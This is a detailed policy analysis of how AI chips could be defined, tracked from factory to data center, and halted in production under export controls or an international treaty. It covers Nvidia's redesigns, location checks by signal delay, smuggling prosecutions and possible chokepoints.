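Nvidia's chips are the best evidence of how designers respond to a definition. The first American rule, of October 2022, covered a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic (a TPP of at least 4,800 in today's terms) and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and then the H800, an H100 with its links slowed too. Both did the arithmetic that matters for AI as fast as the original chips. DeepSeek,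 a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 the regulators replaced their criteria with simpler ones, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). They dropped the test of link speed and added one for performance density. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP just under the threshold of 2,400 and a density of about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The new rule didn't limit memory bandwidth, and Nvidia gave the H20 more bandwidth than the H100. Nvidia took a similar approach with the RTX 5090 D, a gaming card made for China with a TPP of about 4,750.

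In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 as well, this time because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, but it began granting licenses that summer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case approval of exports to China of much stronger chips, with a TPP of up to 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of up to 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the regulators seem to have fitted the TPP threshold to an existing product.

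The same rule makes it harder to design a chip to fall just under the threshold. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared, which excludes new models made for China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must explain any change in the chip's specifications since launch.

Regulators corrected the rule twice, but Nvidia sold H800s for months before the first correction and H20s for more than a year before the second. Nvidia redesigned its chips several times to keep one market. A worldwide production halt would threaten nearly all its sales, giving it a much stronger incentive to design around the definition. Whoever ran the halt would need the power to change the definition within weeks. The draft treaty leaves room for this because it puts the exact definition of an AI chip in an annex that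 has yet to be written.

### Narrow and broad definitions

A narrow definition might cover only data-center chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). That would currently include nearly all the hardware used to train leading models without restricting gaming cards. The obvious way around such a rule would be to use gaming cards instead. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* finds that these cards could technically replace data-center GPUs. It argues that, except in the short term, Chinese buyers have little reason to make the effort if Chinese factories can supply enough AI chips, which are likely to be about as fast as the best gaming cards. Smuggled chips and foreign cloud services would also reduce the need. A worldwide halt would make all these alternatives scarcer and gaming cards more attractive.

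*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that pooled gaming cards would pose "major problems" for inspectors if developers learned to train large models on them. Cryptocurrency miners have already combined large numbers of consumer machines. Whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice a large attempt, according to the paper. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to enforce such agreements, leaves out consumer GPUs and calls for more research on whether they could be used for violations.

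A broad definition would close this gap but burden ordinary buyers. A limit of 1,600 TPP with no exemption for consumer products would cover the PlayStation 5 Pro and many gaming computers, so inspectors would have to watch homes and small offices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that checking the use of even tens of AI chips would mean making sure nobody had secretly put together 100 gaming cards.

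The American rule also has a test for factories, which often do not know what a chip is for. A factory must presume that any chip made on a 16-nanometer or finer process is a controlled data-center chip. One way to rebut the presumption is to show that the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, with a higher limit in later years if it has no high-bandwidth memory. An iPhone's main processor, with around 20 billion, falls under the limit. Transistor counts barely distinguish the RTX 4090, a gaming chip with 76 billion, from the H100, a data-center chip with 80 billion.

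Another solution is to limit how much computing power anyone may bring together, regardless of which chips they use. The draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, or 253,440 TPP. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, or working together on a task. Forty-eight RTX 4090s would reach the limit. By contrast, the new American rule on foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies applies above 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, with linked sites counted together.

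These limits differ because they serve different aims. Under the draft treaty's assumptions, 16 H100s would need two years to complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the size the treaty prohibits, while the 758 H100s would need about 15 days.

Cluster limits work well for a register, which tracks chips to their owners. They are much less useful for a production halt, because manufacturers have to know whether they may make a chip before anyone installs it. A halt would therefore have to define which individual chips it covers, and HBM looks like the best basis for that definition today. Regulators would also need a TPP limit for chips without HBM, set above the level of current gaming cards. Otherwise, manufacturers could avoid the rule by building larger chips with ordinary memory.

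### How many chips a person may own

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests a much lower limit than the American one. Nobody could own more than about eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. The draft treaty sets the limit at 16 but would let its inspection agency lower it to eight.

Critics object that the limit would restrict what private people may own, including people who have done nothing dangerous. The website for If Anyone Builds It agrees that "something would be lost", but argues that the loss would be small because nine H100s cost at least $270,000 and few individuals have them. It also argues that setting the limit too high would be the worse error, because everyone would die, while setting it too low would keep a few people from pursuing interesting projects.

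The point about price is convincing for now. The argument from unequal errors is weaker, since it would support a limit of four chips, or one, just as well as eight. In the notes to the draft treaty, If Anyone Builds It gives more practical reasons for stopping at 16: smaller clusters are increasingly hard to find, and the limit should spare hobbyists and people with a few old game consoles. The treaty would also allow private ownership of chips. Owners of a cluster above the limit might have to move it to a monitored data center but could still use it remotely.

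Some owners of powerful home computers worry more about the future, because a fixed limit would cover more home computers as consumer hardware improves and old server chips get cheaper. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card roughly tripled between 2020 and 2025. If it tripled again, one card would outperform an H100, and seven would exceed the limit of eight H100s. Raising the limit as hardware improves would protect these owners, but the book predicts that better training methods will make small clusters more dangerous, which would be a reason to lower it.

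## Tracking every chip from the factory to the data center

A definition of AI chips is useful only if someone can track the chips it covers. At every step from blank wafer to running server, inspectors would compare what went in with what came out, and whoever held the chips would have to explain any difference. This would create a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip. No government or company keeps one for all AI chips today. The most detailed design is in Articles V and VI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which would create an international agency to maintain the record.

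### Declaring and inspecting the factories

Governments would start by declaring every plant that makes or could make AI chips. Under Article VI, monitoring begins at fabrication and covers logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), testing, packaging and assembly. The list of logic-die factories would be short. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants run the TSMC process behind most current AI chips. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

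If the agency could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until the agency could. Manufacturers would therefore have a strong reason to admit inspectors. Members of the agreement could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. The rules for chipmaking machines would be stricter, because a country that withdrew from the agreement could keep using them for years. The United States and China, the first members of the governing council, would both have to approve each transfer of these machines. The council could also cap annual chip production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows modest growth, so that no country builds up enough spare capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

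Most of the important plants are in Taiwan, which is claimed by China and belongs to few international treaties. Scher and colleagues cite nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits IAEA inspectors under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

They also cite the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years it allowed inspectors to watch the gates of certain former missile plants, where they could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. This method would not work well for chips. A missile needs a large truck, but 1,200 bare dies the size of the H100's weigh less than two kilograms and would fit in a backpack, so inspectors would have to count the dies inside the factory.

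### Counting wafers, dies and scrap

Wafers travel through a modern fab in sealed carriers of up to 25, and the factory's software records each carrier at each machine. Inspectors could compare these records with purchases of blank wafers and with the logs of the lithography machines. This check matters because one unrecorded carrier of 25 wafers could supply about a thousand working dies.

The factory then tests the dies and discards those that fail. A dishonest manufacturer could most easily hide chips by understating the yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 wafers with 60 candidate dies each, roughly the number for a chip as large as the H100, for a total of 60,000 dies. If it reports a yield of 70% when the real figure is 72%, it can hide 1,200 working dies.

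| | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Working dies | 42,000 | 43,200 |
| Failed dies | 18,000 | 16,800 |

Yields vary with the design and the age of the process, so an outsider could hardly dispute a difference of two percentage points, which could hide 1,200 dies. If each became a chip as powerful as an H100, they would fill 75 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored. Across this year's output of about 30 million H100-equivalents, the same difference could hide roughly 860,000.

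Inspectors can close this gap by counting the scrap. Each of the 60,000 candidate dies must end up as either a product or waste, so a factory that reports 42,000 working dies must also show 18,000 failed ones. This factory has only 16,800, so 1,200 dies are missing. The inspectors do not need to know the expected yield, because working and failed dies must add up to the same total at any yield.

The factory could try to fill the scrap pile with fakes or with dies from another product, so inspectors would have to examine a random sample and watch the destruction of the rest. They should count a rejected die as scrap only once it has been destroyed, because a die with defects may still be usable. Each H100 die has 144 processing units, but Nvidia sells it with only 132 switched on, so a die with a few defects can still make a normal H100. One with more defects might work in a cheaper model.

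Tracking memory provides a second check. An H100 uses five working stacks of HBM, so someone who had diverted 1,200 dies would need 6,000 stacks and a packaging line to join them. The memory usually comes from another company in another country, so hiding the diversion would require falsifying several sets of records consistently. This check would miss chips that use ordinary memory.

### Giving each chip an identity

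Once chips are packaged, inspectors need to tell them apart. Manufacturers already give AI chips serial numbers, but anyone can print a false label. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is much harder to copy. The manufacturer records a matching public key at the factory. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A fake without the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

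Advanced AI chips already have such keys, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). The paper suggests using serial numbers for a quick check and the keys for confirmation, since a chip can sign only when it is switched on. A determined owner with unlimited physical access might still extract a key, but would have to do this to each chip without leaving signs of tampering.

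### Recording sales and installation

Someone then has to update the record as chips change hands. One proposal would give this task to an international non-profit called the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database (OHGOOD). The proposal differs from the draft agreement in several ways.

| | Scher and colleagues | OHGOOD |
|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the register | An agency of member governments | An international non-profit |
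| Chips covered | New AI chips until installation, then clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | AI chips that could matter for high-risk training, until a low-risk buyer gets them |
| Transfers | 14 days' notice and approval beforehand | Report within about 7 days |
| Rentals | Inspectors monitor how people use the chips | The register records who rents them |
| Access | The agency and member governments | Public by default |

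Requiring approval before a transfer gives inspectors a chance to watch it, while a report a week later would often arrive after the chips had left the country. OHGOOD would be less of a burden on businesses, however, and it would show who rents chips from cloud companies. An ownership record alone would list Microsoft or CoreWeave but not the AI developer whose models run on their hardware.

OHGOOD might also charge manufacturers a deposit of about 5% of each chip's price and repay it to the current owner over five years. For a $40,000 chip, the owner would receive five payments of $400. A smuggler would willingly give up $2,000 to sell a chip that is scarce in another country. The deposit would be more useful for detecting smuggling than for deterring it, because honest owners would claim their money and inspectors could look for the chips whose payments went unclaimed.

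Small purchases are a weak point in the draft agreement. Eighty front companies could each buy 15 H100s, staying below the limit for monitored clusters, and then pool all 1,200. Scher and colleagues ask governments only to make reasonable efforts to watch for this. They considered requiring registration of every sale above one H100-equivalent but expected few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments had listed the larger clusters. A register of every sale would make linked buyers much easier to spot.

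When the chips reach a data center, inspectors would check that they work and that their numbers and keys match the record. Article V requires governments to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, listing its location and the type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips. Governments would have 120 days to move existing clusters to declared sites, though large data centers could stay where they are. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days.

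### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip can be moved after inspectors leave, so its location has to be checked again later. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 100 kilometers of distance:

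maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away. It cannot be in Hainan, China's southernmost province, because that is about 2,000 kilometers away and the round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds. Several servers can narrow down the area further, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains. Each reply time places the chip within a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

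The owner cannot make a chip's reply travel faster than light. The owner can delay the reply, but that makes the chip seem farther away, so it does not help prove that the chip never left Singapore. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because internet cables rarely run straight, traffic causes delays and the chip needs time to sign the reply. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance.

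Engineers can get more precise results by studying how long signals normally take on each route. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) cites an accuracy of a few hundred meters under good conditions. But these estimates are easier to fool than the simple physical limit, since a private fiber line can be faster than the normal route and make a distant chip look close. If some links use radio, which travels about 50% faster than light in fiber, the physical limit has to allow 150 kilometers per millisecond instead.

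*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the method as having "relatively low precision". That is good enough for enforcing most export controls, where officials need to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden country, although it can be too imprecise near a border. It is also too imprecise for the draft agreement, under which inspectors must know whether a chip is in a declared data center or in an undeclared one across town. A landmark server inside each declared site would help by avoiding the uncertainty of the public internet.

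The agreement would also need servers in China. *D-GATE* (2023) cites research showing that delay is a much less accurate measure of distance there than in Europe or America. More landmark servers would partly make up for this.

Cheaters could also take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements, or copy a chip's secret key into a device near the server. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers in high-risk areas and a central register that ties each chip to an expected location.

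They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million to develop and the servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. An early version has already worked on the H100. They think governments could introduce such checks within about a year, whereas in 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated two to four years. The shorter estimate is for export controls. An international agreement would have to withstand cheating by whole countries, which could take longer to prepare for.

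### Checks in person and by mail

Inspectors cannot use signal delay to locate chips during shipping and storage, because the chips are switched off and cannot reply. Someone could therefore divert them before the first check. Inspectors would have to set a deadline for each shipment to come online and treat a missed deadline as a reason to investigate.

A visit is more reliable but expensive. Video tours are cheaper, though the operator might stage them or generate them with AI. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking staff to do something unexpected on camera, such as open a particular server or hold up a code.

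Their most unusual proposal is the random return request. An official picks chips at random from a register and tells the owner to send them to a nearby embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that has gone to another country will probably arrive late or not at all. The sample can be small. If a company has secretly moved 5% of its chips abroad, a request for 60 random chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of those, even if the company owns a million.

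Avellar and Grunewald argue that data centers could cope because they already replace faulty chips. That may be harder with newer hardware, because Nvidia's large racks have two B200s and a general-purpose processor mounted on one board, and the owner might have to send in the whole board. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognize a replica.

### Accounting for retired chips

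Under Article V, a broken or surplus chip would count as a working one, and would still be tracked, until the agency certifies its destruction. Owners could not salvage or resell its parts without permission.

If owners could write off chips without proof, they could report tens of thousands of working chips as broken and sell them. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, about 90,000 of the 20 million AI chips shipped by the end of 2025 would fail each year. The sample is small, and the estimate excludes chips that owners replace with better models.

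### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia

American law may soon require some of these checks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), in its original form, would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version in March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the government about $12 million by 2031.

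The bill is now part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on December 8. The new export controls are not yet law, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress is on track to pass them within days.

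The Act covers much less than a chain of custody would, because it applies to exported chips and does not require anyone to count wafers or scrap. It also leaves the Commerce Department a wide choice of methods. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, statements by the company and signals from the chip. A signed statement that all the chips are present is far weaker evidence than a signal from each chip, so the Act's effect will depend heavily on which methods the department accepts.

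The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

Nvidia has since largely settled whether tracking is feasible. On November 30 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out GPUs must use Fleet Intelligence, a tool it introduced in 2025. The tool estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the announcement as a shift from the company's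 past opposition to tighter controls.

Fleet Intelligence is a substantial trial, covering more than 100,000 GPUs, but that is only about half a percent of the AI chips shipped by the end of 2025. It also leaves the tracking to the company that profits from selling the chips, although American officials can use the records in audits. A worldwide register would need an independent operator and have to include chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

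### What smuggling shows about present controls

Smuggling into China is the best available test of how tracking works in practice. The estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 is the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and no official count exists. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on December 3 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

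The largest current prosecution involves servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. Prosecutors charged three men linked to the company in March 2026 and added Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, on December 8 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). They accuse Shao of using his companies as a front for orders from Megaspeed, a firm in Singapore, and from customers in China. Shao is a fugitive, and no court has yet ruled on the charges.

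*Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) puts the value of the case at $2.5 billion. That would buy around 60,000 chips at about $40,000 each, the price of a B200 in a full rack. Some of the servers may have contained cheaper chips, and some of the money paid for other parts.

The group allegedly shipped real servers to China and showed American inspectors dummies in their place, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Avellar and Grunewald add that the dummies had copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A test of the chips' secret keys would have exposed the dummies at once. If someone had relayed the test to the real chips in China, the slower response would have been a warning.

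*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that involve shell companies and false paperwork. Federal authorities also arrested the owner of a California company and accused him of helping to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*.

This route can also start with an ordinary sale in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies in America that bought advanced chips and then leased or sold some of them to firms in Southeast Asia. A register that begins at the factory would already cover these chips, while a system that begins at the border depends on someone declaring the export.

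Today's records often end at the first resale. A few large distributors supply many small, scattered resellers. Under American law, Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for a later diversion unless they knew about it. They must look into warning signs but have no general duty to track every chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has a small budget and outdated technology.

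These failures are evidence against relying on paperwork and occasional visits. We can infer less from them about a system that uses cryptographic keys, regular location checks and a complete register, because nobody has tried one on this scale. But they show that buyers will pay for elaborate deception. A worldwide limit on AI chips would probably raise the black-market price and attract better-equipped smugglers, including governments.

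The system would also have to be very accurate. Losing track of 1% of 50 million H100-equivalents would leave 500,000 unaccounted for. At their rated speed, that many H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4 in less than two weeks. They would be far more useful to a cheater in one large cluster than in thousands of small ones, but a large cluster would be much easier to find.

### Secrecy, privacy and foreign control

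Chip companies guard their yields closely, since a yield reveals how well a process works and what each chip costs to make. Counting scrap exposes the yield: in the example above, 18,000 failed dies out of 60,000 means a yield of 70%. If Chinese inspectors worked in TSMC's plants, they might learn things that would help China's own chip industry. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

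Inspectors could count wafer carriers and dies without seeing the recipes for each step, and their agency could keep the results from rival companies and governments. This would protect most trade secrets, but the inspectors would still learn the factory's yield. Manufacturers would have to accept some loss of secrecy, as nuclear companies already do.

Data-center owners worry that a public register would show competitors how much computing power a company has and might reveal military sites. OHGOOD would make the register public anyway so that outsiders could help find errors and hidden chips, and it notes that the IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors. It also considers limiting access to governments or approved researchers. Restricted access seems wiser for rental records, which could reveal a company's plans before it releases a product.

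The location check discloses little. It needs only a signature from the chip and the server's measurement of the delay, not access to the user's data or model. But the software on the chip could do more than its maker admits, so foreign buyers have reason to ask for proof that it does not.

China has already raised this objection. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor and argued that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers. Chinese authorities nevertheless discouraged companies from buying the H20.

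A chip can report its location without letting anyone switch it off, a distinction that Nvidia draws in its answer but critics often miss. The draft agreement would permit both functions, however. Article VII allows for chips that the governing council can disable remotely if it cannot verify how their owners use them. China would have a veto on that council, which it does not have over American export rules. Smaller countries would have no veto, and they might reasonably fear that the United States and China could together shut down their data centers.

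## Stopping production and what could be made instead

If production stopped, inspectors would not have to track new chips around the world, but governments would have to choose which step in the supply chain to stop. That choice would affect how soon deliveries of AI chips ended, which other products ran short and how easily outsiders could verify that production had stopped.

### Where to stop production

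Some steps in chip production have far fewer suppliers than others. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, compares them with a standard index that adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. Ten companies of equal size score 1,000, and a monopoly, such as ASML's on EUV machines, scores 10,000. Chip-design software scores 2,030, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) 4,174 and advanced packaging 8,100.

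A ban on new EUV machines would still take effect slowly, because fabs would keep making chips for years with the machines they already have. Ending maintenance of those machines would work faster. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a fab needs service engineers, spare parts and continual adjustments to its processes. Nobody has tested how long a fab could run its EUV machines without ASML. PauseAI reports that the machines also have remote kill switches, intended mostly for use if Taiwan is invaded, which could presumably stop EUV printing at once. But the same machines also print the processors in new phones and laptops, and memory makers use them for ordinary memory.

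TSMC could instead refuse to start new wafers for AI chips. A wafer spends roughly three or four months in an advanced fab, and the finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its dies leave the fab. If TSMC completed the wafers already in progress, deliveries would continue for about seven months. At this year's rate of 30 million H100-equivalents, these deliveries would add about 17 million to the existing stock.

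If advanced packaging stopped, deliveries of AI chips would end after about 8 weeks, during which another 4.6 million H100-equivalents would ship. If HBM production stopped instead, deliveries would last slightly longer, because packaging plants would first use up their stock of memory. Advanced packaging and HBM are used almost only for AI chips, although some scientific supercomputers and networking equipment also need HBM. Memory makers could switch their factories to ordinary memory. Buyers of phones and computers might benefit, since HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as ordinary memory of the same capacity, according to Micron.

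Stopping production at the packaging step would leave millions of unpackaged dies, which a cheater could package later in secret. More dies would come out of the fabs for months unless TSMC also scrapped its unfinished wafers. Inspectors would have to seal the dies or watch them being destroyed.

A ban on designing new chips would have the slowest effect of all, because it would freeze designs at their current level while Nvidia went on selling its existing models. It would also be hard to verify, because engineers can work on a design in any office. Regulators could do more by restricting what the chip designers buy. Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, bought about 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025. If the United States made them stop ordering, most AI chip production would lose its buyers.

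| Stopping point | When AI chip deliveries would fall | Other products affected | How outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EUV machines | After a year or more | All advanced chips, gradually | Count ASML's shipments |
| EUV maintenance | Probably within months | Phones, laptops, memory | Inspect service records and machine logs |
| AI wafers at TSMC | After about 7 months | Few | Place inspectors inside the fabs |
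| HBM | After about 8 weeks, plus stocks | Supercomputers, some networking | Watch the memory makers' stacking lines |
| Advanced packaging | After about 8 weeks | Supercomputers, some networking | Watch a small number of packaging plants |
| New chip designs | After a year or more | Few | Very difficult |

The most practical halt would probably stop packaging, HBM and AI wafers together. Stopping packaging and HBM would cut deliveries quickly, and stopping wafers would prevent a stockpile of dies. A threat to withdraw EUV maintenance could remain in reserve for a fab that refused to cooperate.

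### Refusing AI orders or closing the fab

AI chips accounted for only about 12% of advanced logic dies in 2025, so TSMC could turn away AI orders and keep the same fabs busy with other chips. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of the growth of AI video, projects that this share will rise considerably as AI chips move to TSMC's newer 3-nanometer processes. A later halt would therefore leave TSMC with more orders to replace.

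Outsiders can fairly easily tell whether a fab has closed. A working fab uses a lot of electricity and needs constant deliveries of gases and chemicals, and some chips require as many as 500 different chemicals. Inspectors could seal the lithography machines, or remove an essential part from each and store it in another country.

Checking that a working fab makes no AI chips is harder, because its power use and deliveries would look much the same either way. *If Anyone Builds It* describes such checks as feasible and says that AI chips differ clearly from phone chips. The notes to its *Article VI* say that AI chips have a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and specialized circuits for multiplying tables of numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 fabs that matter for AI chips, so inspecting them would not require a large organization.

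These inspectors could use photomasks, the plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of a chip. A fab cannot print a die without its masks, and an advanced chip needs a set of about 70. Inspectors could lock up the sets for known AI chips, list the others, and compare randomly chosen dies with the approved designs under a microscope. A large die would be a useful warning sign, because an H100 die is about eight times as large as a phone processor.

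A cheater might still design a small AI chip and describe it as a phone processor, since phone processors also contain some AI circuits. But matching one H100 would take many of these chips with fast connections between them, which inspectors at the packaging plants would have a good chance of noticing.

Closing a fab also does more lasting damage. Its yield depends on staff who adjust the process every day, and once they find other jobs, reopening could take a long time. Someone who wants to dismantle the industry may welcome this, but it is a serious drawback for governments that intend to resume production, and another reason for them to refuse AI orders and leave the fabs open.

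### Who could give the order

The governments in the supply chain mostly have strong powers over exports and weaker ones over what factories make for customers at home. They could still do a lot with export controls, because AI chips and the goods used to make them cross several borders. TSMC works in Taiwan with Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and South Korean memory, and sells mainly to American companies.

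The United States has the most power over chip production in other countries. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to foreign-made chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei, if the factories used American equipment or software. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders and ended shipments to the company that September. A similar rule could cover AI chips from TSMC and HBM from SK Hynix and Samsung, which all depend on American equipment. But export law probably couldn't be used to stop sales to American customers, who buy most AI chips, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law to stop those. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct scarce materials toward national defense, but its purpose is to obtain goods, so courts might reject an attempt to use it to shut down an industry.

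Export powers can still have large effects at home. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article on how to halt AI systems, explains that Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A chip manufacturer could separate its customers more easily.

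The Netherlands requires permits for exports of EUV machines and could refuse them. It also has a 1952 law meant to keep goods available, though that purpose would make it an awkward basis for a production halt. The government used the law in September 2025 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip company. China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips, carmakers ran short, and the Dutch government suspended its order after seven weeks. The episode shows that other countries can retaliate within days.

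Taiwan's president can issue emergency decrees to protect national security, but the legislature must confirm them within ten days. The government also owns about 6% of TSMC. But Taiwan has a strong reason to refuse to halt production, because many Taiwanese believe the world's dependence on TSMC helps protect them from China. If a halt spared phone and laptop chips, much of that dependence would remain.

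South Korea licenses exports of strategic goods and could use those controls to withhold HBM from packaging plants in Taiwan. Japan's influence comes from materials. Japanese companies such as JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are leading suppliers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography requires. In July 2019 Japan began to require a separate license for each shipment of photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. South Korean fabs kept running because Japan approved shipments and buyers found some other sources. A complete ban would have been harsher, but restricting materials looks like a less reliable way to stop production than restricting HBM or packaging.

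Taiwan alone could stop most AI chip production, and South Korea could cause a severe shortage. Both rely heavily on the United States for defense, so either would find it hard to keep this up against American opposition. An American government that wanted a halt would have a much better chance of persuading the others.

### Paying the companies

Governments might have to pay for a halt, and past cases set no clear rule for how much. In 1942 the American government closed most gold mines to free workers and equipment for the war. The owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court decided that the government owed them nothing because it had not taken over the mines. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power plants, and in 2021 it agreed to pay four utilities that owned them about €2.4 billion.

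If AI chip production stopped, Nvidia would lose most of its business, while memory makers could sell ordinary memory and TSMC could fill part of its capacity with other orders. Governments would have to choose whether to compensate for wasted investment, such as an idle packaging plant, or for the profits that shareholders had expected. Compensating for expected profits would cost many times as much, because investors value Nvidia mainly for its future AI sales.

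Even where the law requires no payment, compensation could reduce resistance and discourage cheating. Engineers are a particular concern because anyone evading a halt would need their knowledge. Krueger has suggested surveillance. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests an alternative for AI researchers, modeled on a 1990s program in which the United States paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. A similar program could work for chip engineers too, especially if their factories had other chips to make.

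### A fallback or a first step

Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a fab must stop making AI chips only if inspectors cannot track it. The notes to Article VI mention a ban on all new AI chips as an alternative if governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. A ban would leave smugglers with fewer chips to divert, but people would lose the benefits of using those chips for anything other than AI development. *How to Catch a GPU* also treats a full halt as the worst case, and considers it unlikely because the industry is so concentrated that inspectors could follow every chip.

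Knaan Harpaz and Krueger trust inspections less. If governments cannot verify limits on training, as Knaan Harpaz argues in *We need a hardware moratorium now*, permitting new chips under supervision means permitting them for any purpose.

One weakness of the argument is that a halt would leave 50 million H100-equivalents in place, and if inspectors cannot tell how people use AI chips, they cannot supervise these either. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, says new chips are much easier to track than those already sold. Tracking would therefore be most likely to fail for existing chips, which a production halt would not help anyone find. Krueger's plan is more consistent because it would also remove existing chips.

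A better reason to limit production applies even if tracking works. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan under which the United States and China would pause frontier AI development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors counted chips and audited data centers. Compute would keep growing during the pause, so a country that secretly broke the agreement could overtake the paused frontier in less and less time. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as it does now, the world would have almost 120 times as much after five years, and a cheater with 1% of it would have more than the whole world had when the pause began.

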